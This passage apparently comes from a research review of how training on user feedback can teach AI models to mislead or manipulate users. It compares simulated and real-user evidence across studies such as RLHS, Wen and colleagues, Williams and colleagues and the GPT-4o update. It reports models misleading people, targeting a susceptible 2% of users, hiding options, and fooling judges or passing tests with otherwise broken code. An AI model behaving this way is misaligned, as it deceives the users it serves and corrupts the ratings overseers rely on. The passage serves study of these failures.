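Laidlaw and colleagues suggest a way to extend the method to chatbots. One language model would play a user with a written task, and another would judge at the end whether the assistant had completed it. For programming, the goal could be to pass a set of tests, some of them hidden from the simulated user. An assistant would then gain nothing by fooling the user if its code failed the hidden tests, but it could still learn to fool the judge, or to pass the tests with code that fails in other ways.

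### How much rests on real people?

Results from simulated users and small tasks may not carry over to real life. The table shows where each piece of evidence involved people.

| Evidence | Source of the training signal | Who tested the result |
|---|---|---|
| *RLHS* | A language model playing customers | Simulated customers, then 200 people |
| Wen and colleagues | Reward models fitted to human judgements, or two simple tests | 45 people |
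| Williams and colleagues | Language models playing users | Language models |
| OpenAI's GPT-4o update | Several sources, including ChatGPT users | ChatGPT users |
| *AssistanceZero* | The true plans, with a simulated builder | A simulated builder, then people |

Models misled real people in Wen and colleagues' study. Real people also regretted purchases in *RLHS* and found AssistanceZero helpful. Only simulations support the claim that a model can single out a susceptible 2%, and the five-product experiment on hiding options was also simulated. Dandekar and colleagues' driving study measured real people's ratings but didn't train an AI on them. OpenAI's case is the only one in which ratings from a system's own users helped to train it before users tried the result, and it had no control group.

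Liang and colleagues checked how well their simulated customers matched people. In ten shopping scenarios, with 30 people judging each, the simulated customer always preferred the same store as the majority, and its actions matched people's 95% of the time. This is good evidence for simple shopping tasks, where everyone has the same stated requirement, but weaker evidence for users who are lonely, angry or unsure what they want. Even the real shoppers spent none of their own money and learned the outcome from a message a few minutes later.

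Long tasks are also largely untested. Williams and colleagues tried conversations of up to ten steps, but training became unstable and produced no more harm than training on conversations of one or two steps. They suspect that their training method was too weak, and expect manipulation to become more effective as methods improve. An agent that works for hours could make many decisions its user never sees, and some consequences might appear only after the user has rated the work. None of these experiments tests how people rate such work, or whether asking for ratings later would help.

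Ethics also limits what researchers can test. Williams and colleagues note that repeatedly deploying their models to real users would be expensive and could be unethical, since the models might encourage drug use or violence. *RLHS* simulates outcomes partly for the same reason. Researchers can let participants make an imaginary purchase they come to regret, such as a television, but to study the most harmful kinds of advice they will probably have to keep relying on simulations and records of what deployed systems have already done.
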